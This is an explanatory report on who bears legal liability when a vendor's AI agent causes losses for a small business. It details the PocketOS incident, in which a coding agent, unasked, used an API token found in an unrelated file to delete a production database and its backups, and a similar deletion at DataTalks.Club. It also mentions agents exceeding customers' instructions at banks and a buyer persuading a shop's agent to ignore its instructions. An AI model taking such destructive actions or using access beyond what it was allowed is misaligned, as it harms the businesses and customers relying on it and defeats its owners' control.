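# Who bears the cost when a vendor's AI agent causes a loss for a small business

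## The parties, the kinds of loss and the PocketOS case

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as sending messages, moving money, changing records or running code. An ordinary chatbot only returns text. Small businesses now rent agents by subscription and connect them to the accounts on which the business runs. Some of an agent's actions are consequential, meaning that they change money, data, rights or obligations in a way that is costly or impossible to reverse. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, so when an agent takes a consequential action by mistake, one of the companies or people around it bears the loss. Which one depends on their contracts, on statutes and court-made rules about liability, on insurance, and sometimes on who is willing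 and able to repair the damage.

### Who has a contract with whom

The chain starts with the model developer, which trained the model inside the agent. The vendor builds a product around that model, adding written instructions, tools and permission settings, and sells it to businesses. Sometimes one company does both jobs. Anthropic, for instance, sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, and also supplies models that run inside other vendors' agents. The agent's actions take effect in connected services, such as a cloud host, a payment processor, a bank or an email provider. The small business is the deployer, which uses the agent and links it to those services. The chain ends with the business's own customers, who may not know that an agent is involved.

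The small business has separate contracts with the vendor, each connected service and each customer, and the vendor has one with the model developer. There are usually no other contracts in the chain. The business rarely has a contract with the model developer, and its customers have none with the vendor or the host. The vendor and the host may never have dealt with each other, even though the damage often happens when the vendor's agent sends a command to the host's system. Because the small business has a contract with almost every other party, it is the easiest one to bill for the loss.

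Most of these contracts are standard terms, a fixed text that the customer accepts by clicking or by using the product. A small business does not negotiate them, and often nobody there has read them before something goes wrong.

### Losses and claims, contract and tort

First-party loss is harm to the small business itself, such as the cost of rebuilding data, missed sales, or money the agent sends to the wrong account. A third-party claim is a demand against the business by someone else the agent harmed, such as a customer whose booking vanished. One mistake can cause both. The distinction matters because a vendor's promise to pay, or an insurance policy, may cover only one of them.

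To claim in contract, the business has to show that the vendor promised something and failed to deliver it. The same contract may limit what the vendor pays for breaking that promise. With some exceptions, only the parties to a contract can sue on it.

A claim in tort rests on a duty that the law imposes whether or not anybody agreed to it, such as the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others, so a business can bring one without having a contract with the defendant. But tort law usually does not compensate pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or damage to other property, and a lost weekend of bookings looks a lot like that. A small business has a contract with the vendor, but that contract includes the vendor's own limits on liability. It normally has only a tort claim against the model developer, and tort law may not cover its loss.

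### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Both PocketOS and its customers are small companies. In the spring of 2026, PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote code with Cursor, an AI code editor whose agent can run commands. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor's maker was then Anysphere; Hof (2026), in *Trump kneecaps Anthropic, SpaceX bags Cursor and Databricks debuts AI agent coworker*, reported SpaceX's purchase of the company in June. Anthropic was therefore the model developer, Cursor the vendor, Railway the connected service and PocketOS the deployer, and the car rental firms were PocketOS's customers.

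Nearly everything known about what the agent did comes from one person, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. He described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on 25 April, the day after they happened. On the Friday afternoon, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail that did not fit. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the storage attached to a service.

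To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands to another company's system. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single command to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface that lets programs control the service. The volume held the production database, the live one with the rental firms' bookings. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too.

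Railway confirms what happened on its own servers. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same command and describes an agent that found a token on the user's machine and used it against a production volume. It is less clear why a repair meant for staging hit production. The only explanation comes from the agent, which wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would stay within staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared a volume.

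Headlines called that output a "confession". The agent produced it when the founder asked why it had deleted the Railway volume. It quotes a standing rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them, and another rule, in capitals and with an expletive, against guessing. Crane writes that the wording matches Cursor's documented instructions to the model and PocketOS's own project rules. Read literally, the git rule does not cover the deletion, because git is a tool for managing versions of code and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The rule's obvious purpose does cover it, and the agent's text treats the rule as applying.

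The agent's confession is decent evidence of which rules it had been given, but it doesn't reliably show why the agent broke them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that language models generate text from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation, and that agents can produce whatever appeases the user.

A model can ignore written rules of this sort because they do not block any commands. Cursor advertised stronger protections. The founder, Crane, quotes its documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands liable to alter or destroy production environments, and advises that a person approve privileged operations. Neither prevented the deletion, and the public record does not explain why. In particular, Crane does not say whether the agent had to ask for a person's consent through an approval prompt before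 each command, or whether PocketOS had let it run commands automatically, a choice that Cursor's standard terms also cover.

In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, a lawyer's commentary from the firm Seyfarth Shaw, Priebe (2026) assumes that the configuration did not enforce manual approval and suspects over-reliance by whoever set up Cursor. This is plausible, but it is a guess. Cursor's position looks much worse if the approval prompt was on and failed, but much of the complaint against Cursor would no longer hold if PocketOS had switched the prompt off.

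The founder also lists earlier failures of Cursor's agent. In December 2025, by this account, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in the mode meant to restrict the agent to planning, after an agent kept executing commands despite being told to run nothing. This history could matter in a dispute, because a company that knows about a fault has more difficulty arguing that a later accident was unforeseeable. However, the fault would have to be the same one as in the PocketOS case, and nobody has shown that it was.

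### What Railway's system allowed

Crane blamed Railway more than Cursor, as Tom's Hardware also noted in its first report, *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). One of his complaints was that the API neither required confirmation, such as typing the volume's name, nor warned that the volume held live data. Railway concedes this. Abdelwahab explains that until that week, deletions through the API were immediate and irreversible, while the same deletions through the dashboard were delayed for 48 hours.

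Priebe mistakenly describes the command as "unauthenticated". It carried a valid token, so Railway's system could not distinguish it from an instruction PocketOS had chosen to give. Abdelwahab makes the same point, noting that the API accepted the request as it would have accepted one from any of the customer's own scripts. The mistake matters because a host has a much better defence when it carries out a command sent with its customer's valid token than when it lets an intruder in.

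Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect gave full access, and that nothing warned customers of this when they created one. Abdelwahab answers that customers could limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope, covering the whole account. But Abdelwahab concedes in the same post that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

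Both can be partly right. The narrower tokens on Railway's list differ in which workspace, project or environment they reach, and none is described as limited to managing domains. A token confined to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But a token for managing the live site's domains presumably had to reach the live environment, and it might well have allowed deletions there.

Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists among the feature's limitations that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". This supports the founder's account of the design, but it also shows that a customer could have found this out in advance. According to the founder, the newest copy that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. The implication that the company had no fresher copy anywhere else also rests on the founder's word.

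### The weekend and the recovery

On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new sign-ups were missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories at Stripe, the payment processor. Stripe also went on billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database, a problem the founder expected to take weeks to fix. By the time of the post, the old copy was running, the rental firms could work again with large gaps in their data, and PocketOS had contacted lawyers.

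Later accounts, including Priebe's, report an outage of more than 30 hours, but in the founder's post that figure is the time since the deletion during which Railway could not say whether it could recover the data. There is no record of how long the rental firms were without working software.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides agree it took 30 minutes once the founder and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in direct contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway keeps "disaster backups" offsite in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Abdelwahab adds that the old deletion path had also made the customer's backups look unavailable on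 screen, which helps explain why the founder believed everything was gone.

The half-hour job took two days. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought a colleague was already working on the ticket. The founder had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion. In the post, the founder quotes a startled reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper had not responded in public, so it is hard to establish when Railway's management knew. The timing matters for the money because, although the agent caused the loss, slow support accounted for a good share of its size.

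Railway then changed the API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours. A reply in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's forum confirms that the dashboard had long had such a grace period and that the API command had not.

PocketOS was lucky, and other customers could not count on the same rescue. In May another small business, a children's science education franchise in Atlantic Canada, wrote to the same forum after a command had wiped the contents of its production database. It is unclear from the thread, docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, whether an AI agent was involved. The owner cited the PocketOS rescue and asked for the same, but the request was refused. In the PocketOS case the whole volume had disappeared, an infrastructure-level event for which Railway held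 a snapshot. The franchise's volume was intact and only its contents were missing, so there was nothing to restore unless the customer had made backups.

In June, Railway's support bot told another user, in persone950's thread *Database Recovery*, that the company does not recover data lost through "user-initiated actions", though the user's databases turned out to still be there. A later Railway guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, says that only offsite copies made by the customer survive when a volume is deleted. PocketOS was rescued, but Railway's documentation gives customers no reason to expect the same.

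A similar accident had happened in March with a different vendor and host. Chandler recounts that Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using a Claude Code agent on shared infrastructure when it deleted the platform's production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev had upgraded to a more expensive support plan. Grigorev blamed himself for handing too much over to the agent. He afterwards took precautions involving backups and deletion protection but did not change the agent.

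### Who controlled what, and who paid

Several companies had a hand in the conditions that led to the loss at PocketOS, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Who controlled it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour: a deletion nobody requested | Anthropic, through training; Cursor, through its instructions to the model | Railway confirms the deletion; the task, the guess and the broken rules rest on the founder's account alone |
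| Agent guardrails: nothing stopped the command | Cursor built them; PocketOS chose the settings and wrote the project rules | Founder's account alone; the settings are not public |
| Token scope: power over the whole account | Railway designed the tokens; PocketOS created this one | Both agree that it was too broad and disagree about the alternatives |
| Credential storage: the token sat in a file within the agent's reach | PocketOS | Both agree |
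| Immediate deletion through the API | Railway | Railway confirms |
| Backup design: backups deleted with the volume | Railway designed the feature; PocketOS decided what to copy elsewhere | Railway's documentation confirms the design; the age of the last usable copy rests on the founder's account alone |

If almost any row had been different, the loss would have been smaller or would not have happened. The agent could not have used the token had it been stored somewhere else. A two-day delay would have made the deletion only an annoyance, and with a copy from the previous night held by another company, PocketOS would have lost one day's bookings at most. The case is therefore hard to settle by asking who caused the loss, because each company can truthfully point to something another failed to do. The others can point to PocketOS too, since it controlled where the token was stored and whether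 a recent copy existed elsewhere. In its defence, the founder says the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do.

The costs followed a different pattern.

| Cost | Who bore it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the old copy, rebuilding bookings, sorting out billing records | PocketOS | Founder's account alone |
| Contact with lawyers | PocketOS | Founder's account alone; no amount given |
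| Missing bookings and emergency manual work at rental counters | The car rental firms, and probably some of their customers | Founder's account alone |
| Recovering the data and changing the API | Railway | Railway's account; the founder confirms the recovery |
| Refunds or compensation | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | No report of any payment |
| Costs to Cursor or Anthropic | None publicly known | No statement from either company |

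Nobody has published a dollar figure for these losses. The founder mostly describes labour of a kind that is difficult to claim for. PocketOS did much of this work to keep its customers running, before any of them is known to have made any demand. Strictly, the labour is a first-party loss, though its purpose was partly to prevent third-party claims. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* likewise lists PocketOS both as the deployer of the system and, alongside the car rental businesses, as a harmed party.

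Railway's standard terms give a small business little basis for recovering a loss. Its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated in January, makes the customer liable for all uses of the service that result from the access Railway gave it, and responsible for its own backups. The agreement also treats dealings between the customer and another provider as solely a matter for those two. Whether PocketOS was on these terms or the ordinary ones is not public, but according to Railway's own summary, its ordinary *Terms of Service* also cover the customer's responsibility for its credentials, a cap on damages, and a duty to defend Railway against certain claims by third parties.

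Cursor's terms of June 2025 place all risks of using the AI's suggestions on the user (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). So a customer who complains to the host about the agent must take the complaint to the vendor, which has already assigned the risk to the customer. A court may or may not enforce all of those terms.

### What followed

Railway was the only one of the three suppliers to give its side publicly. In a statement to Leib, who was reporting for ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions, a phrase that treats the agent as the customer's responsibility. Cooper also acknowledged that the API command had lacked the delay and said Railway had since added it. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither article includes a reply. Tom's Hardware had seen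 no statement from either company. By early December 2026, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly on the case, and there was no public sign of a lawsuit, claim or settlement.

That silence has several possible explanations. After the data was recovered, the remaining loss may have been too small to justify hiring lawyers. The contracts may have discouraged PocketOS from making a claim. Or it may have made one without it becoming public, since Railway's terms send disputes to arbitration, which usually leaves no public record, and a settlement could also be private. The founder's mood had softened by the Tuesday, when he told Leib that he was still "extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day, though he had thought the company was protected.

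No court has ruled on who should have paid. *AI and the Law*, an overview by a litigator at the New York firm Wilk Auslander, opens with the PocketOS case and treats legal responsibility for such a loss as unresolved, with negligence, product liability and agency law all potentially relevant. It adds that courts that have begun to address the question have consistently leaned towards holding the business that deployed the system responsible. On that approach, the car rental firms, which did nothing to cause the loss of their bookings, would have sought compensation first from PocketOS. None of them is publicly known to have made a claim.

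## What the business owes to outsiders when its agent acts

An AI agent's promises, orders and payments normally bind the business that deployed it, even if nobody there saw them beforehand. The agent is not a legal person, so the law treats it as a tool and its user as bound by the result. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior judges and lawyers, takes the same starting position on English law.

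When an employee or another legal agent makes a deal, the business can also avoid being bound by showing that the legal agent had no authority to make the deal and that the outsider had no good reason to think otherwise. This defense will rarely work for software. A shop that lets an AI agent take orders on its website has given every visitor reason to think that the agent is authorized to do so, and visitors cannot see the agent's instructions. Some companies state in their terms that the bot has no power to bind them. *AI Concierge Services*, a post by the law firm Morgan Lewis about travel-booking bots, cautions that such statements may not be decisive, because the design of the service, the bot's authority and the confirmation process may also matter.

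### Contracts that nobody read

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted. It calls a program that acts or replies without a person's review an "electronic agent", a term that fits an AI agent well. Under section 14, reproduced in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person who has reason to know that their own actions will cause the program to complete the deal. The business cannot object that it never intended the contract because, according to the Act's official comments, the intention comes from programming and using the machine.

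Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the comments, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent. In one example, a computer sends out a purchase order when stock reaches a set level, which counts as an order by the owner. A business can still try to prove that a hacker sent the message, where its security procedures become evidence, but it can't use that defense when its own agent made a mistake.

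The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions. In the comments, they recognized that more autonomous programs might appear while the Act was in force, and they left it to the courts to adapt. It is hard to find a business's intention in a discount that its AI agent made up, but courts have a good reason to find one, since otherwise the customer's contract would have no other party.

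Section 10 covers errors and mostly protects the person dealing with the business's agent. If a customer who wants 10 boxes types 100, and the shop's agent ships them without asking for confirmation, the customer can cancel by promptly reporting the error, following reasonable instructions for returning the goods and taking no benefit from them. The shop cannot remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the problem with a confirmation screen. Only an individual who made the mistake while dealing with somebody else's program has this right. If the shop's agent makes the mistake, section 10 helps the shop only where both sides had agreed on a procedure for catching errors and the customer failed to use it. Otherwise the shop must rely on the general law of mistake.

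The Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations body for trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), is newer and closer to how small businesses now use agents. It has force only in countries that enact it. It covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as AI agents do. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from breaking a legal rule.

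The guide lists several factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. A small business that rents an agent has little control over how it works, but it deployed the agent and benefits from it, so it will usually be the user. The guide notes that third parties now run many of these systems, and it leaves claims against them to other law.

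Article 8 is an optional exception that stops the other side from relying on an automated action if the business could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it. Both conditions are hard to apply to AI agents. A business that knows its agent sometimes makes things up may struggle to argue that an invented price was unexpected. According to the guide, information about the system's design may be relevant, but the user may not readily understand it.

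Articles 7 and 8 apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, so businesses that regularly trade with each other can write their own rule, but a walk-in customer will not have agreed to one. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute had not approved the draft when they circulated it in May.

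### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on an automated promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Relying on the chatbot's answer, Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied within days. The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

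Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

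Commentators often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for more than it decided. In a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have had a defence. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The chatbot only gave information; if an AI agent had issued the refund itself, the case would have raised the different question of whether the airline could get the money back.

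Even so, Air Canada's main argument is unlikely to help many other businesses. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI itself caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

### When two programs trade by mistake

Moffatt was a person who read a message and believed it. If the outsider also uses a program, the two sides may make a contract without any person knowing its terms. This matters because the law of mistake usually depends on what the other party knew.

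The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that ran with almost no human involvement. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its programs, which then lost its feed of outside prices. Fewer orders were left on the exchange. Quoine's system wrongly flagged two other customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

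B2C2's price was the best available. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, partly so that the software would keep running if it found no other orders. In 13 trades at around 250 times the market rate, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won.

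Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two buyers had been mistaken and B2C2 must have known it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The majority held that where a program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, a court should examine what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. This also covers someone who discovers the problem later and lets the program keep running to profit from it. The court asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and had acted to exploit this. It found that he had not.

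The majority also held that the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Both programs had worked exactly as programmed. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed the trades to be undone because any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

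The majority's test is hard to apply to a rented AI agent. Boonen wrote the program for his own company and could explain why the number was there. A small business did not write its agent, and the people at the vendor and model developer who did may never have heard of the business. Nobody chose the particular price that the agent offered, either. The majority's reference to the person running the program is more useful. If the owner of a small business notices that its agent is buying from a supplier at an obviously mistaken price and lets it continue, a court can treat the owner as knowing. If nobody was watching, the test may produce no answer, and Mance's approach then seems more attractive.

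### A price 90% too low

Suppose a furniture shop sells a chair for $250. A café owner asks the shop's AI agent for a price on 40 chairs, and the agent offers them at $25 each. The café owner accepts, so the shop has apparently sold $10,000 worth of chairs for $1,000.

The shop can first argue that there is no contract. An advertisement is usually only an invitation to make an offer, but a specific quotation to a named buyer, ready for acceptance, is usually an offer. If the shop's terms say that an order is final only when a member of staff confirms it, there may be no contract until then. This protection is weak if the shop also lets the agent send the confirmations.

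If there is a contract, sections 9 and 14 of the US Act attribute it to the shop, and section 10 does not help because the café owner made no error and had not agreed to any checking procedure. The shop would then have to rely on the law of mistake. US courts generally follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that judges treat as persuasive. It allows a party to cancel a contract for its own serious mistake about a basic assumption if it did not bear the risk of that mistake. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. English courts are stricter and offer little help unless the mistake was about a term and the other side knew, or perhaps should have known, of it.

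Unlike the buyers in *Quoine*, the shop can say that the mistake concerned a contract term, the price. Its position is closer to the online seller's in *Digilandmall.com*, an earlier Singapore case that the *Quoine* judges relied on. That seller listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and a group of buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The seller did not have to fill the orders because the buyers knew that the price was a mistake. Under the test from that case, a buyer who deliberately ignores an obvious mistake also counts as knowing about it.

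| What happened | Can the shop escape? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The café owner had seen the $250 price on the shop's website | Probably | The owner knew, or had reason to know, that $25 was a mistake |
| The shop was advertising a clearance sale, and the owner knew no other price | Probably not in England; in the US, only if enforcing the sale would be unconscionable | A bargain looked believable |
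| The owner had persuaded the agent to ignore its instructions | Probably | The owner had reason to know that the shop did not want the deal |
| The café's own AI agent accepted, and no person saw the price | Unsettled | *Quoine* looks to the programmers, and none of them chose this price |

In the US, the shop also has to show that it did not take on the risk of the mistake. The café owner could argue that anyone who lets an AI agent quote prices without a minimum accepts that some quotes will be far too low. The shop could answer that people who type prices by hand also make mistakes, and courts excuse some of those. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), the California Supreme Court let a car dealer out of a sale after a newspaper had printed a price $12,000 too low. It is not clear which argument would win, but the shop's chances are better if it had set a minimum price that the agent got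 around, and if it reported the mistake before the owner relied on the order, for instance by selling the old chairs.

If the shop cannot escape the contract, it has to deliver at $25 a chair or pay damages, normally the difference between the contract price and the market price. Either way, it is about $9,000 worse off than if it had sold the chairs at list price. It may then try to recover this loss from the vendor, but the café owner does not have to wait for the outcome. According to a law firm's analysis summarized by PYMNTS, contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators".

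### When the agent pays

A payment is harder to undo than a bad quotation, which can sometimes be withdrawn before any money moves. A business also has fewer rights over payments from its account than its owner has with a personal account. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what US consumers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers, but it only covers accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, which excludes the accounts of even the smallest companies. The Act may not help even consumers when an agent makes the payment, because a transfer by someone the consumer gave the means of access to is generally not unauthorized until the consumer has told the bank to stop such transfers. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections in this area "murky".

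The main law for wire transfers and similar payments from business accounts is not the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which does not apply to them, but Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, another model text that the states have enacted. It requires the business to cover a payment order that the business authorized or that agency law otherwise attributes to it. The business usually has to cover an unauthorized order too, if it had agreed with the bank on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code, and the bank followed that procedure in good faith.

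The business can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who had gained access through a source it controlled. This rule is meant for outside fraud. It is little help to a business that gave its own agent the login, because the bank cannot tell the agent's order from one by the owner.

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $4,800 invoice but enters $48,000. The business had authorized the agent to pay invoices, the login was genuine, and the bank followed the payment order. Article 4A has a rule for duplicate payments, excessive amounts and wrong recipients, but it protects the business only if the business and the bank had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, the business followed it, and the bank would have caught the error had it done the same. Few small businesses have such a procedure.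 Without one, the business has to ask the supplier for the extra $43,200. The supplier normally has to return money it was not owed, but collecting it may be slow. If an agent's error sends money to a stranger who has since closed the account, recovery may be impossible.

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50. The limit applies to business cards as well as personal ones, although a company with ten or more employee cards can agree to give it up. Use is unauthorized only if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. If a business gives its agent the card number to buy supplies and the agent orders the wrong printer, the purchase is probably authorized, because the seller had good reason to accept the card and the business received a printer. The business has a better case if the agent found the card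 details by itself, much as the PocketOS agent found its token, and used them for something nobody had requested. Even then, the bank could reply that the definition covers only use by another person, and that the agent was the business's own software.

UK law gives the smallest firms more protection. Under its payment rules, businesses with fewer than ten staff and modest turnover have broadly the same right as consumers to a refund of unauthorized payments. But a payment is authorized if the customer consented to it, so much the same dispute arises over what the business had allowed its agent to do.

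In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). Axios had reported that agents were going beyond customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*. In November, the US banks JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America tightened their rules on third-party access and warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes, according to the Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

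Such warnings should worry a business more than a consumer. A bank cannot use its terms to take away a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It also cannot contract out of Article 4A's main rules on unauthorized orders, but those rules probably do not treat an order from the customer's own agent as unauthorized. A business that shares its password with an agent against the bank's rules may also have broken its account agreement, which would weaken any request for voluntary help from the bank.

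Other connected services may refuse agents too. PYMNTS reports that in March 2026 a federal court temporarily barred a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity from logging in to Amazon accounts. The account holders had agreed to the logins, but Amazon had not. The case was on appeal in June.

### Customers' personal data

Outsiders can also have claims over what an agent does with their data. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its early thinking on agentic AI in a report that is not formal guidance. The ICO considers organizations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It acknowledges that responsibilities can be hard to sort out when several suppliers are involved in one agent.

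A small business usually decides why its agent uses customers' data, which makes it the "controller" under UK data protection law. The vendor is often a "processor" that handles the data on the business's behalf. If the agent emails one customer's medical details to another, the business has to deal with the complaint. It also has to notify the regulator, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It cannot put this duty off until it knows why the agent sent the email.

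The customer may also have a claim against the vendor. A processor is liable for damage if it broke the duties the law places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. If an agent does something the business told it not to do, the customer could try to rely on that rule, although the vendor would reply that the business chose the agent's settings and gave it the data.

### When an outsider can sue the vendor directly

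The most important US exception so far comes from employment law. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026), he says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him. Mobley had no contract with Workday and sued it instead of the employers.

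He could do this because federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that employers had handed Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, which would make the company their legal agent. PYMNTS describes the screening tool as the agent, which is confusing because software cannot be a legal agent or a defendant.

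In May 2025, Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Some of the surviving claims are under California's employment discrimination law, and the plaintiffs tied these to Workday's headquarters in the state, according to Morgan (2026) in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*.

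On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each customer switches on and configures the features. This argument implies that the employers made the decisions. If the court accepts it, the applicants may have to sue one by one. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives 9 March 2027 as the date of the hearing on the age collective. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

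The theory will not help most outsiders who lose money because of an AI agent. Mobley can use it because Congress extended liability to employers' agents, but no similar statute covers a lost booking or a wrong quotation. Under ordinary agency law, a legal agent that makes a contract for a named principal is usually not liable on that contract, so the café owner with the $25 chairs would gain nothing by showing that the vendor was the shop's legal agent. Legal agents are liable for their own torts, but the outsider would have to prove that the vendor was negligent or its product defective, and the business may face the same kind of claim.

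A successful claim against the vendor does not release the business, which remains liable for its own hiring decisions. Federal discrimination statutes apply only to employers with at least 15 employees for race, sex and disability, and at least 20 for age, but state laws often cover smaller firms. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

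## What vendors' standard terms say about an agent's actions

A business that has to honour a bad quotation, or that has lost its own records, will usually turn next to the vendor and its standard terms. Several vendors now mention agents in these terms, mainly to make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Older clauses on quality, the types and amounts of loss covered, and disputes are at least as important in determining how much the business can recover.

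### Which contract applies

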